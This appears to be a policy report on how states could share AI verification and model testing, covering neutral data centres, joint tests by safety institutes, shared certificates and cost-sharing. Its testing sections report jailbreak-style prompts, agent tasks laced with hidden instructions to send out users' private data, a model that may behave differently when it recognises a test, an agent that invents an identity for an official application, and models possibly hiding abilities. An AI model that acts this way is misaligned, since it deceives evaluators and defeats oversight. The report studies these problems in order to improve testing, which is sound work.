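Harack and colleagues say that states could plausibly start building a neutral data centre immediately, but that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They know of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking capabilities, and they expect that reaching that level of security would take years of intense work.

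A neutral data centre would be an especially attractive target because, over time, it would process some of the most valuable secrets of all five host states, along with the verifiers' tests. It would also have to admit inspectors from rival governments, some of whom might be spies. Every sensor that helps one side confirm what is happening could also give the other side a new way to break into the centre's systems.

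Cutting all of the data centre's outside connections would protect it from many attacks, but each government would also want daily confirmation that nobody had tampered with the machines. Letting cameras and sensors send their readings out would mean the site was no longer completely cut off, but without those readings the governments would have to rely on staff inside. Harack and colleagues suggest allowing a few tightly controlled kinds of signal out, but they leave open how to monitor a fully isolated site.

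The AI chips are harder to check. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of examining all of them destroy the chip. Even after examining one chip this way, nobody can prove that the next is identical. China might fear a hidden weakness in a chip designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have the same fear about one from Huawei. Isolation would make it harder for such a weakness to leak data, but the weakness could still make a false result look genuine.

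The two sides could run each check on both American and Chinese chips and compare the answers. This would probably work for simple tasks, such as recalculating commitments. It would be harder for checks that repeat training, because different kinds of chips may round numbers differently, which could look like cheating.

Secret test questions create a similar difficulty. The prover needs to know that the verifier's tests are not designed to extract military or commercial secrets, but the tests lose much of their value if the prover can read them. Restricting the output to an agreed yes or no limits what a dishonest test can reveal. But even one answer could reveal something important, such as whether a model can find weaknesses in a particular weapon.

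A first neutral data centre could therefore work with public models and harmless data while teams from both sides tried to break in. American and Soviet scientists tested nuclear verification methods together during the Cold War. Harack and colleagues also recommend publishing some of the designs and paying outsiders who find flaws. This would help find many ordinary mistakes, but an intelligence agency that found a serious flaw might keep it secret to use later.

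## Can a model be tested once for many countries?

A neutral data centre could check how a developer trained a model, but governments may also want to know what the finished model can do. A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A safeguard test checks whether the model refuses to help with dangerous tasks, and whether a user can trick it into helping anyway.

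Neither test can check the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in the twenty-state example. Testers can count a model's weights but not the operations used to train it. A model trained just over the cap could pass every safety test, and one trained far below it could fail. An unexpectedly strong score would justify rechecking the developer's declaration, though a better algorithm could also explain the score.

Governments already share testing more than any other part of verification. To test a model, they don't need a treaty or access to a data centre, or anyone's permission if the developer has published the weights. They have mostly used public test questions, so they have risked few secrets.

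### The network of institutes

An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In November 2024, ten governments and their institutes launched a network in San Francisco. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* describes the network's purpose as building a scientific basis for safe and trustworthy AI. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

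The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network now concentrates on how to measure AI well. It does not license models, and no member has to accept another's results. NIST said in February 2026 that the American institute intends to use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

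NAAIMES finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. It covers tests that software marks, often with another AI model as the judge. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people carry out difficult tasks, and how to interpret the results. An agreement on dangerous models would need most of these. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

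### What happened in the three joint tests

American, British and Singaporean teams ran the first trial in October and November 2024, testing Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, on three public sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that on school maths problems the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams then compared their code and records, and found that their programs read the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

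The teams also got different scores on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, though faulty code was not the cause this time. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving the instructions. If an agreement had set a limit of 80, only the United States would have reported a breach. For dangerous capabilities, the highest score is usually the most useful, because a determined user would also look for the best instructions.

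The second test, published in February 2025, covered ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's rules. Singapore ran them on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Australia repeated the test in Mandarin, and Japan in Japanese. An AI judge marked the answers, then people from the institutes marked them again.

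Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Human markers occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also found that human and automatic marking disagreed especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, some of them from an internal French test.

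The third test, in July 2025, examined agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe its two parts in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In the first, led by Singapore, two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's private data elsewhere.

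One model passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by using a tool incorrectly. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of tasks on average, and a second on about 28%. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. In one case, they classified a task as harmless even though it told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts.

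Britain led the second part, in which two other models attempted 119 hacking exercises up to ten times each. In one set of 79 exercises, the same model both succeeded and failed on about half. A laboratory that ran each exercise only once could therefore report a noticeably different score by chance. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, so their scores may have been too low.

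As of November 2026, the network does not appear to have published a fourth joint test. South Korea and Singapore have run a smaller joint test of whether AI agents leak data. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports that most leaks came from misunderstandings and invented details rather than malicious behaviour, and that human and AI judges again differed.

### Who controlled the tests?

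A country that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models. They found no record that Kenya or Canada had run one. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them, and Kenya had no documented right to run them again. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

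The published results would also be of little use to a government deciding whether to allow a particular product, because the second report does not match scores to models and the third does not name its models.

Companies have little control over who tests a model with public weights, because anyone can download it. They have much more control over who tests a model they have not released. In 2024, the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that they ran separate tests, told Anthropic their findings before the release, and published only the American results on biology. Other countries had to wait for whatever the two institutes made public. Some leading companies have since promised outside evaluators more access to their operations. Brookings' commentary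 on these promises, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), names the remaining problem in its title.

### How countries rely on shared tests of medicines

Reliance means using another body's test results in place of one's own. Many countries already do this through the World Health Organization's (WHO) prequalification programme for medicines, which began in 2001 and initially covered treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

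The manufacturer pays for the studies of its medicine and sends the data to the WHO. Assessors, many of them from national regulators, review the data, while inspectors visit the factories and the laboratories that ran the studies. UN agencies use the resulting list of approved medicines to decide what to buy. Manufacturers also pay fees, and donors have covered much of the remaining cost.

After prequalification, each national regulator still decides whether the company can sell its medicine in that country. If the manufacturer agrees, the WHO can give its confidential reports to the regulator, which then aims to decide within 90 days and may still refuse.

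In 2004, WHO inspectors found serious faults in studies that outside laboratories had run on generic HIV medicines from two Indian companies. The WHO removed several of the medicines from its list until the companies could provide sound evidence. The removals disrupted supplies in many countries at once, but they also warned all of those countries, including those that could never have inspected the laboratories themselves.

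### How countries accept one another's security certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory, usually a private company, to test its product. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About thirty countries have agreed to accept one another's certificates, though some issue none of their own.

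The members periodically review one another's certification bodies. A member can also refuse a certificate for reasons such as national security.

The standard has seven levels of testing, and members at first accepted one another's certificates up to level four. Some members, particularly the United States, came to doubt that laboratories in different countries did comparable work at the higher levels. In 2014, the members lowered the general limit to level two, but they still accept certificates up to level four if the laboratory tested the product against a specification the members wrote together. A smaller group of European countries continued to accept higher levels from one another.

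Certification can also miss a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers discovered that widely used security chips, certified at a level above four, were producing weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

### What would a shared certificate for AI look like?

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a common UN framework for testing the most advanced models. It also proposes templates that countries could use to recognise one another's work. The twenty states could combine features of the two existing systems.

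A developer would pay into a common fund, and the shared body would choose an accredited laboratory. This would remove a weakness of the Common Criteria, under which manufacturers choose and pay their own laboratories and may prefer a lenient one. The laboratory would test one version of the model, and a second team would check its work. The certificate would list the tests, settings and scores and include a cryptographic commitment to the weights. Any state could then check whether a model in use was the one the laboratory had tested, if the developer let it compare the files.

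The certificate would also need to give a margin of error. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the 95% margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a model that passes 46% of 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take nearly 2,400 tasks. The margin accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by poor questions or a lenient judge.

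States could agree to accept certificates for some purposes and not others. For example, they might rely on one laboratory's test of whether a model helps with fraud, but require two laboratories in different countries to test whether it helps with biological weapons. A state that refused a certificate would have to give its reasons to the others, so they could check for the same problem.

Testing a model once for many countries would spare the developer twenty separate rounds of tests, and fewer laboratories would hold the model's weights. But China and the United States would probably not accept certificates from each other's institutes. Each would want to take part in the testing or repeat it.

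### Models that change, and models that notice the test

A medicine stays the same after approval unless its manufacturer changes it, but AI developers often update their models. They can also change a model's behaviour without altering its weights, by giving it new instructions, filters or tools. A commitment to the weights would not reveal such changes, so the certificate would have to cover the whole system. Common Criteria certificates apply to a particular version of a product and normally expire after five years. An AI certificate might last only a few months, with a short test after each update and a full one after a major change.

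Models with public weights are a harder case, because anyone can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. A certificate for their safeguards would apply only to unmodified copies. A capability test would remain more useful, but retraining can improve capabilities too.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In the third joint test, one model showed signs of this at least twice in English and the other at least five times. In one case, the agent invented an identity and used it in an official application, while describing the task as a simulation. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. A model could also behave better than usual in a test it recognises, which would be more dangerous for anyone relying on the certificate. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools. A laboratory could also compare its results with records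 of ordinary use, if the developer provided them.

A low score on a capability test does not prove that a model is harmless. The model may be hiding an ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions, as the differences in the first joint test suggest. A certificate should therefore describe what the laboratory tried as well as what the model failed to do.

### Why English tests are not enough

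Safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, and none to 75 prompts in English. The true rate in English could still be as high as about 4%, but the gap is too large to be chance alone. Software translated the prompts and a small AI model marked the answers, so some of the 35 may have been counted by mistake.

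The experiment took about two hours on one laptop. A country could run something similar in its own language before accepting a foreign certificate, and ask for a full test if it found a problem.

Translation alone does not make a test fit a country. Vij and colleagues found that English names left in translated prompts made the tests less effective, and they recommend adapting each prompt to the local culture. The models also often avoided a direct "no" in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, and a foreign grader might mistake a polite refusal for agreement. Some risks are local too. Kenya's tasks on phishing and impersonation came from people who knew the frauds that Kenyans face.

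### How can countries share a secret test?

Developers can't train a model to pass a test if the questions are secret, but the network published the questions from its second joint test online. NAAIMES now suggests keeping questions or answers private. Canada's institute also argues for withholding test material that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, while publishing as much as possible about the method.

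NIST has started a similar programme. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026 that outside experts can contribute test questions, and developers can submit models for testing without seeing the questions. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Sharing a secret test with more countries makes a leak more likely. If each holder had a 1% chance of leaking the test each year, the annual risk of a leak would rise from 2% with two laboratories to 18% with twenty states. Confidential computing could hide the questions from the developer, but the states would still have to trust whoever wrote the questions.

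Each of the twenty states could contribute some questions and see only its own. Two laboratories would hold the full set and publish a cryptographic commitment to it before testing began. Every year, they would replace a third of the questions, chosen at random, and publish the old ones that were safe to release. Other states could then check these for poor translations, wrong answers or political bias, and use the commitment to confirm that they were the original questions. They would find any faults only after the questions had been used, but they would not have to rely entirely on trust that the test was good.

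### Regional centres and calls for shared laboratories

Countries that share a language or have similar risks could also share a laboratory. A Kiswahili test written in Kenya could be useful in Tanzania and Uganda. On 27 October 2026, AICE Africa and Eswatini's national standards authority launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Eswatini. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the centre will train regulators, auditors and technical staff from African institutions. The partners also plan a report on African AI standards and a meeting in Mbabane in July 2027. The centre's testing laboratory is still a proposal.

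Such a laboratory would need lasting access to models and computers. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI or examined how others did so, and all of them relied on temporary resources. Only two gave African teams a high degree of independence, and in both the team controlled the computers and the design of the work. One of the two, a study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used only about 20 hours of processor time. Testing the largest models would require far more, or the developer's permission to use its service. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, run the models directly and be free to publish its findings.

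Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, was one of several people who called for wider sharing in October 2026. He told a conference that every country needs some basic safety infrastructure, whether it builds, borrows or buys its AI. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, he also wanted common testing standards and certified auditors, much as in accounting. At the same conference, Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, opposed handing cybersecurity to international institutions and preferred cooperation among willing partners.

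Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggested that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and South Africa share testing facilities. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument that these countries could also require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. That would give a shared laboratory a way to put pressure on a company that refuses to submit its model, which the institutes' network cannot do.

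### Who would still need their own experts?

Every state that acts on a certificate needs at least a few people who can read it critically. For example, the published accounts of the third joint test disagree. Seah and colleagues write that one hacking model, Model E, did worse when testers made its answers more random, while Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's summary gives the opposite result. Somebody presumably swapped the labels, and a government that read only the summary would have no way to know.

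The five host states would probably want full testing teams, because their companies build the models and their rivals would question the results. States that use AI in their armed forces, hospitals or power grids would need people who can test it in those settings. If the shared tests do not cover a country's main languages, that country would need speakers of those languages to write prompts and mark the answers.

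The remaining states could manage with a smaller team. It would check that the certificate matches the version in use, that the tests cover the risks the government cares about, and that the margin of error is small enough for the decision. It would also run short tests in local languages. UK AISI reports that France's institute gives similar advice to evaluators with few resources. It suggests that they first identify the decision the test should inform, then run simple tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

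These teams would also need a right to challenge the laboratory. In the first joint test, the three institutes got different maths scores and found the cause only because they shared code and records. The agreement could give every state access to the same material, except the secret questions and weights, and let any state ask a second laboratory to repeat the test. A state with no specialists could join a regional centre, whose staff could make the challenge on its behalf.

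## What does sharing cost, and when is it cheaper?

No one appears to have published a cost estimate for a full AI verification system, but the main technical studies describe the work that states would have to pay for. Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to need major investments in verification equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists what engineers would have to design and build, including network taps, sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and small secure computing clusters. Scher and Thiergart give rough development times. Anyone who wants to compare shared and separate systems has to estimate the costs from the budgets of similar bodies and the prices of a few parts.

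### What similar bodies spend

CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a 2026 budget of $139.3 million for the test-ban network. This counts each euro as one dollar, so the cost in dollars depends on the exchange rate. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026. Further verification work that depends on extra contributions would bring the total to about €224 million. Members of the chemical weapons body approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, according to OPCW (2025).

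National AI institutes are smaller. The British science ministry (DSIT, 2025) plans to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) £60 million a year until 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years, the Lowy Institute reports, or about A$7.5 million a year.

| Body | Latest budget | Staff | Who pays |
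|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | $139.3 million (2026) | 325, of whom 218 work on verification | Mainly members, through compulsory contributions |
| IAEA, nuclear verification only | €171.4 million (2026) | 280 inspectors in 2021, plus other staff | Members, through compulsory contributions, with voluntary extras |
| OPCW | €82.9 million (2026) | About 500 | Members, with small repayments from some inspected states |
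| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year from 2026/27 | More than 100 technical staff | The British government |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years | – | The Australian government |

None of these budgets directly shows what AI verification would cost. The CTBTO looks for explosions, which distant sensors can detect, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to find out what chips had calculated. The IAEA and the OPCW check physical materials with methods that scientists have refined for decades. Their budgets also leave out most of what governments and plant operators spend on keeping accounts and receiving inspectors. The British and Australian institutes test and study models but don't check whether other countries are keeping an agreement.

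Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports roughly 3,000 field checks. Dividing the IAEA's verification budget by that number gives a rough cost of about €57,000 a check, including the analysis, equipment and management behind it. The IAEA spends 74% of its whole operational budget on staff. An AI inspectorate would probably spend a larger share on equipment, at least in its first years.

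### How much work would separate systems repeat?

If each of the five hosts admitted separate inspectors from the 19 other states, there would be 5 × 19 = 95 inspecting relationships, compared with five under a single inspectorate. In general, *n* states with *h* hosts among them have *h*(*n* − 1) relationships if they inspect separately and *h* if they share an inspectorate.

Sharing saves more inspection relationships as the agreement grows. A new member without large data centres adds five relationships if states inspect separately and none if they share. A new member with large data centres raises the separate total from 95 to 120 and the shared total from five to six. If inspectors also had to look for hidden chips in the fifteen other states, the original twenty members would have 380 relationships without sharing and 20 with it.

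Other parts of the work do not multiply this way. The next table shows what some of them cost for five hosts with 20,000 chips each.

| Part | Twenty separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits to the hosts | 1,140 visits, about €65 million a year | 60 visits, about €3.4 million a year |
| Chips for secure analysis | $300 million | $60 million |
| Model testing | £1.2 billion a year | £120 million plus A$135 million a year |
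| Storing a year of outgoing traffic | Up to €112.5 million | The same |
| Replacing all the hosts' AI chips | Up to $3 billion | The same |

These costs are illustrative. Visits are priced at the IAEA's average, though checking 299 chips might take longer than a typical nuclear visit. The secure analysis estimate compares twenty national centres with four shared ones. It assumes that each centre has 500 H100s at $30,000 per chip, and it leaves out buildings and guards. For model testing, the separate version gives every state an institute funded at the British level. In the shared version, two states have institutes of that size and the other eighteen have teams funded at the Australian level.

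The storage figure comes from Cankaya and colleagues, who consider a very large cluster that sends out 200 million tokens (the word fragments a language model produces) a second. Storing a year of that traffic would take 1,260 petabytes. At €500 per 28-terabyte drive, that would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the data centre's cost. A 20,000-chip site would probably need less storage, and compression would reduce the amount further. The prover needs to keep only one set of these records, however many states want to check them, provided that all the states accept the same commitments.

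No published price appears to exist for taps, sensors or secure enclosures in the quantities an agreement would need. This gap is serious because the largest figure in the table depends on those prices. If the hosts had to replace all their AI chips because of weak security, the 100,000 chips in the example would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, and sharing an inspectorate would not reduce that cost. Taps and sensors added to existing chips might avoid much of it, so designing these devices well could save more money than merging all the inspectorates.

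The number of visits also depends on the number of sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes gathering AI chips in declared facilities, partly so that inspectors can monitor them. If each host instead spread its 20,000 chips over twenty sites, a joint inspectorate visiting every site monthly would make 1,200 visits a year, slightly more than twenty separate inspectorates would make to five large sites. Moving chips into fewer buildings can therefore save as many visits as combining the inspectorates, though the hosts would have to pay for the move. Distributed training would limit these savings, because verifiers might have to monitor fairly small sites too.

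### When does sharing break even?

A simple model shows how many members a shared system needs before it saves money. Let *F* be the cost of one full national system, and suppose that each of *n* states would build one. Separate systems then cost:

*nF*

A shared system costs more than one national system. Engineers from rival countries have to inspect its equipment, several sites have to guard against interruption, and a second laboratory has to repeat important tests. Call its cost *kF*, where *k* is greater than one. Each state also keeps some experts and equipment of its own to check the shared work, at a cost of *r*. The total is:

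*kF* + *nr*

Sharing is cheaper when this total is less than *nF*. Rearranging gives:

*n* > *kF* ÷ (*F* − *r*)

For example, let *F* = 100, *k* = 3 and *r* = 20, in any unit of money, such as millions of dollars a year. The right-hand side is 300 ÷ 80 = 3.75, so sharing is cheaper with four or more members. Four members would pay 380 together, against 400 for separate systems. Twenty would pay 300 + 400 = 700, against 2,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *k* or *r* for AI verification.

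Different values change the result considerably:

| *k* | *r* | Members needed to save money | Cost for twenty members | Saving compared with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 400 | 80% |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 700 | 65% |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 13 | 1,400 | 30% |
| 3 | 60 | 8 | 1,500 | 25% |
| 6 | 60 | 16 | 1,800 | 10% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 2,100 | −5% |

With many members, the total cost depends more on how much national capacity each state keeps than on the cost of the shared system. Raising the shared system's cost from 300 to 600 adds 300 to the total, while raising each state's own spending from 20 to 60 adds 800. The saving cannot exceed 1 − *r*/*F*, or 80% in the main example, because every member keeps paying *r* however large the group becomes.

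For model testing, the budgets of the two national institutes give a rough idea of what *r* might be. Australia spends about 6% as much a year on its institute as Britain does, at roughly two Australian dollars to the pound. However, Australia's institute is new, and a government might need a larger team before it could confidently challenge a foreign laboratory.

The model assumes that all states would keep the same amount of national capacity, which is unlikely. If two of the twenty members kept full systems at 100 each, as the United States and China might under the draft treaty on superintelligence, and the rest spent 20 each, the total would be 300 + 200 + 360 = 860. If all five hosts kept full systems, the total would be 1,100, still little more than half the cost of twenty separate systems.

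A more serious objection is that twenty separate systems might never exist. Most of the fifteen states without large data centres would probably not build one if they had to pay for it alone. If only the five hosts built systems, they would spend 500 in total, which is 200 less than a shared system for all twenty would cost. The extra 200 would give fifteen more states evidence about whether the others comply. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much their participation adds to the agreement, which could be a great deal if one of them might otherwise let a host hide chips on its territory.

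Some costs, such as replacing insecure chips, are the same with or without sharing. Adding 2,000 to each side for these costs would leave the break-even point at four members, but the saving for twenty members would fall from 65% to about 33%. A government that heard only the 65% figure could overestimate its savings.

### Costs that the model leaves out

The first omission is the time it takes to set up a shared system. Twenty years passed between the first expert work on exchanging seismic data and the opening of the test-ban treaty for signature. If states already have separate AI systems, they lose a year of savings, or 1,300 in the main example, for each year they spend negotiating a shared one. If they have none, they go without verification in the meantime. The draft treaty cites an estimate that ideal solutions would take two to five years to develop, while less secure but potentially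 workable ones might take only months. States could negotiate the rules during development, so at least some of the negotiating would add no delay.

Verification can also slow the chips it monitors. If checks slowed the five sites by 2%, the hosts would lose the work of 2,000 chips, which cost $60 million. Nineteen uncoordinated verifiers might slow the sites more. But a joint system has to satisfy its most suspicious member, which may insist on checks that others consider unnecessary.

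Scher and Thiergart favour a method that would let a group of perhaps 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for efficient training across many groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and that inspectors would not need to see any code. The main drawback would be lost flexibility, because the host could not use those chips even for a large permitted training run unless the verifiers agreed to lift the limit.

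Joint approval can also cause expensive delays. If two members disagree about a software update and a 20,000-chip site stands idle for a week, the host loses about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $6.7 million, more than the shared inspectorate's visits would cost in a year. The agreement could set a deadline of a day or two for objections to routine updates, but members would then need enough staff to read the updates in time, which would raise *r*.

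### Free riding

A state can benefit from a shared system without paying its share. If the inspectorate publishes its findings, even states outside the agreement can read them for free. In the main example, twenty equal payers each pay 15 toward the shared cost. If five stop paying, the other fifteen have to pay 20 each.

The inspectorate could send detailed evidence only to members that pay. This would give states a reason to pay, but fewer governments would be checking the evidence for mistakes. It could be particularly hard on poor countries, which may have missed a payment for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Suspending a member's vote on the budget might be a better first penalty, because all members would still receive the evidence.

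States may also save money by cutting their own experts. If nineteen governments are already checking the inspectorate's work, the twentieth gains little by doing the same. But if every government reasons this way, nobody will notice when the shared system goes wrong. The agreement could require each member to keep a small team or lend staff to a regional one, and the members could occasionally test these teams with a deliberately faulty report.

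### Late payments and frozen budgets

Even members that intend to pay often pay late. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's compulsory contributions, down from about 94% a year earlier. Only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full. The OPCW called on 32 states to clear their arrears. In a statement on the IAEA's 2025 accounts, the EU put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, more than a quarter of what the agency had charged its members for the year, and warned that the agency could run short of cash.

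Late contributions can be almost as harmful as unpaid ones. The OPCW says its past surpluses came mostly from contributions that arrived too late to be spent in the intended year. An organisation can therefore cancel work for lack of cash and later report a surplus. The OPCW covers such gaps from a reserve fund, but the fund's target of €8–9 million would pay for only five or six weeks of normal spending.

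An AI inspectorate could not safely stop work for long, since a secret cluster could reach the cap in about a month. It might need a reserve that covers six months. In the main example, that would be 150, half the shared system's annual cost, and members would have to pay it before the work began.

Members can also freeze a budget while the work grows. The IAEA's members agreed to keep its 2026–27 budget at the same level, without the 3.8% a year the agency had proposed to cover rising prices. In another statement, the EU said it expects the agency to need more money for safeguards as the amount of nuclear material and number of facilities increase. The wider UN is short of money too. IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the UN's regular budget fell by $270 million from 2025.

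Under a frozen budget, the CTBTO has postponed replacing ageing stations by making their main equipment last longer, but it warns that it cannot keep running equipment beyond its useful life. In 2025, its members agreed to put $9.9 million from an earlier surplus towards maintaining the network, but the EU has still expressed concern about how the 2026–27 freeze will affect its upkeep. AI hardware goes out of date much faster than seismometers, so a shared verification centre would probably need new chips every few years. Its budget should cover these replacements from the start.

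### Who should pay?

The simplest formula is the United Nations scale, which sets each state's share mainly by national income and gives poorer countries a discount. Governments already know how it works. CTBTO's *The Organization* confirms that most of that body's money comes from compulsory contributions. Income is a reasonable guide to what a country can afford, but it has little to do with how much inspection the country needs.

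The scale also makes a shared body depend on a few members. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If the twenty states together accounted for 80% of the UN scale, the United States would pay 27.5% of the new body's budget and China 25%. If the United States then stopped paying, the other nineteen would have to raise their contributions by 38% to keep the budget the same.

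Such a large share could also make the arrangement more expensive for the largest payer than working alone, even if the group as a whole saves money. A state saves money only if its share of the common cost is below (*F* − *r*) ÷ *kF*, which is 26.7% in the main example. The United States would pay 82.5 for the shared system and 20 for its own experts, a total of 102.5, compared with 100 for a separate system. It might still join, because an inspectorate that others trust could be worth more to it than the extra cost.

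Members could instead pay according to the compute they host, as recorded in the shared chip register. Costs would then fall on the states that cause most of the inspection work, and funding would rise as they installed more chips. As a small precedent, some inspected states reimburse the OPCW for chemical weapons inspections, though it expects only €247,835 from them in 2026, or 0.3% of its budget. The IAEA expects to recover about €1.5 million under some of its safeguards agreements.

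The table compares the two formulas for a shared cost of 300, with equal numbers of chips in the five hosts.

| Member | By UN scale | By compute hosted | Half by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer, a host with 27.5% of the scale | 82.5 | 60 | 71.25 |
| Small host with 1% | 3 | 60 | 31.5 |
| Rich state without large data centres, with 8% | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Poor state without large data centres, with 0.01% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.015 |

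If fees were based only on compute, the five hosts would pay for their own inspection and could weaken it by paying late together. They would also have another reason to leave chips off the register, although the fee per chip could be tiny if many countries joined. A budget as large as the CTBTO's would come to about $7 per chip a year if spread over the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but about $1,400 if spread over only the 100,000 chips in the example.

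A levy on developers would move the cost from taxpayers to the companies whose work needs checking. Developers could pay a fee for each model test, as medicine manufacturers do for WHO prequalification, or chip buyers could pay a charge on each new chip. International funds that compensate victims of oil spills already collect money directly from companies. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pays an amount based on figures its government reports.

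Income from a levy would be less predictable than contributions from states. If the agreement reduced the number of large training runs, a levy on those runs would raise less money, but inspectors would still have to search for secret ones. Governments would also need to pass laws to collect the levy, and where the state owns the developer, the state would be paying anyway. Companies should have no say in which laboratory gets the money, because laboratories might otherwise compete by being lenient.

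A mixture would probably work best. Members could fund the permanent staff and the reserve according to the UN scale, hosts could pay for inspections based on the chips they host, and developers could pay for tests of their own models. The agreement could also cap any state's share of the common cost at 20%. The largest payer in the example would then pay at most 60 for the shared system and 20 for its own experts, less than the 100 it would spend alone, and the budget would lose less if it withdrew.

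## Why would a state trust a system it does not control?

A shared system that saves money is still a bad bargain for a government that thinks the system could be used to deceive it. A state with its own system knows that nobody else can switch it off, choose where it looks or read its findings first. Russia could stop monitoring stations on its territory from sending data in 2019, and the host of a neutral data centre could seize the building, but neither could so easily blind another country's satellites. A state that works alone can also keep its suspicions secret. In a shared body, a request to examine a particular warehouse shows the other members what the state suspects, and one of them might warn the owner.

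Separate systems are also harder to fool all at once. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on verification between hostile states, assumes that attackers will practise in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the tricks that work reliably. A cheater facing twenty different systems would need many tricks and could not practise on equipment that its rivals kept secret.

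This independence has limits. A state can operate its own sensor inside a foreign data centre only with the host's permission. Harack and colleagues write that a state watching from outside can learn only the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investments in compute and power. Most of the twenty states in the running example would also have to buy their equipment from someone else.

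### Evidence that only one country can check

In February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite images to the UN Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Other governments could not check the sources. France, Russia and China were not persuaded and wanted inspections to continue. After the invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles.

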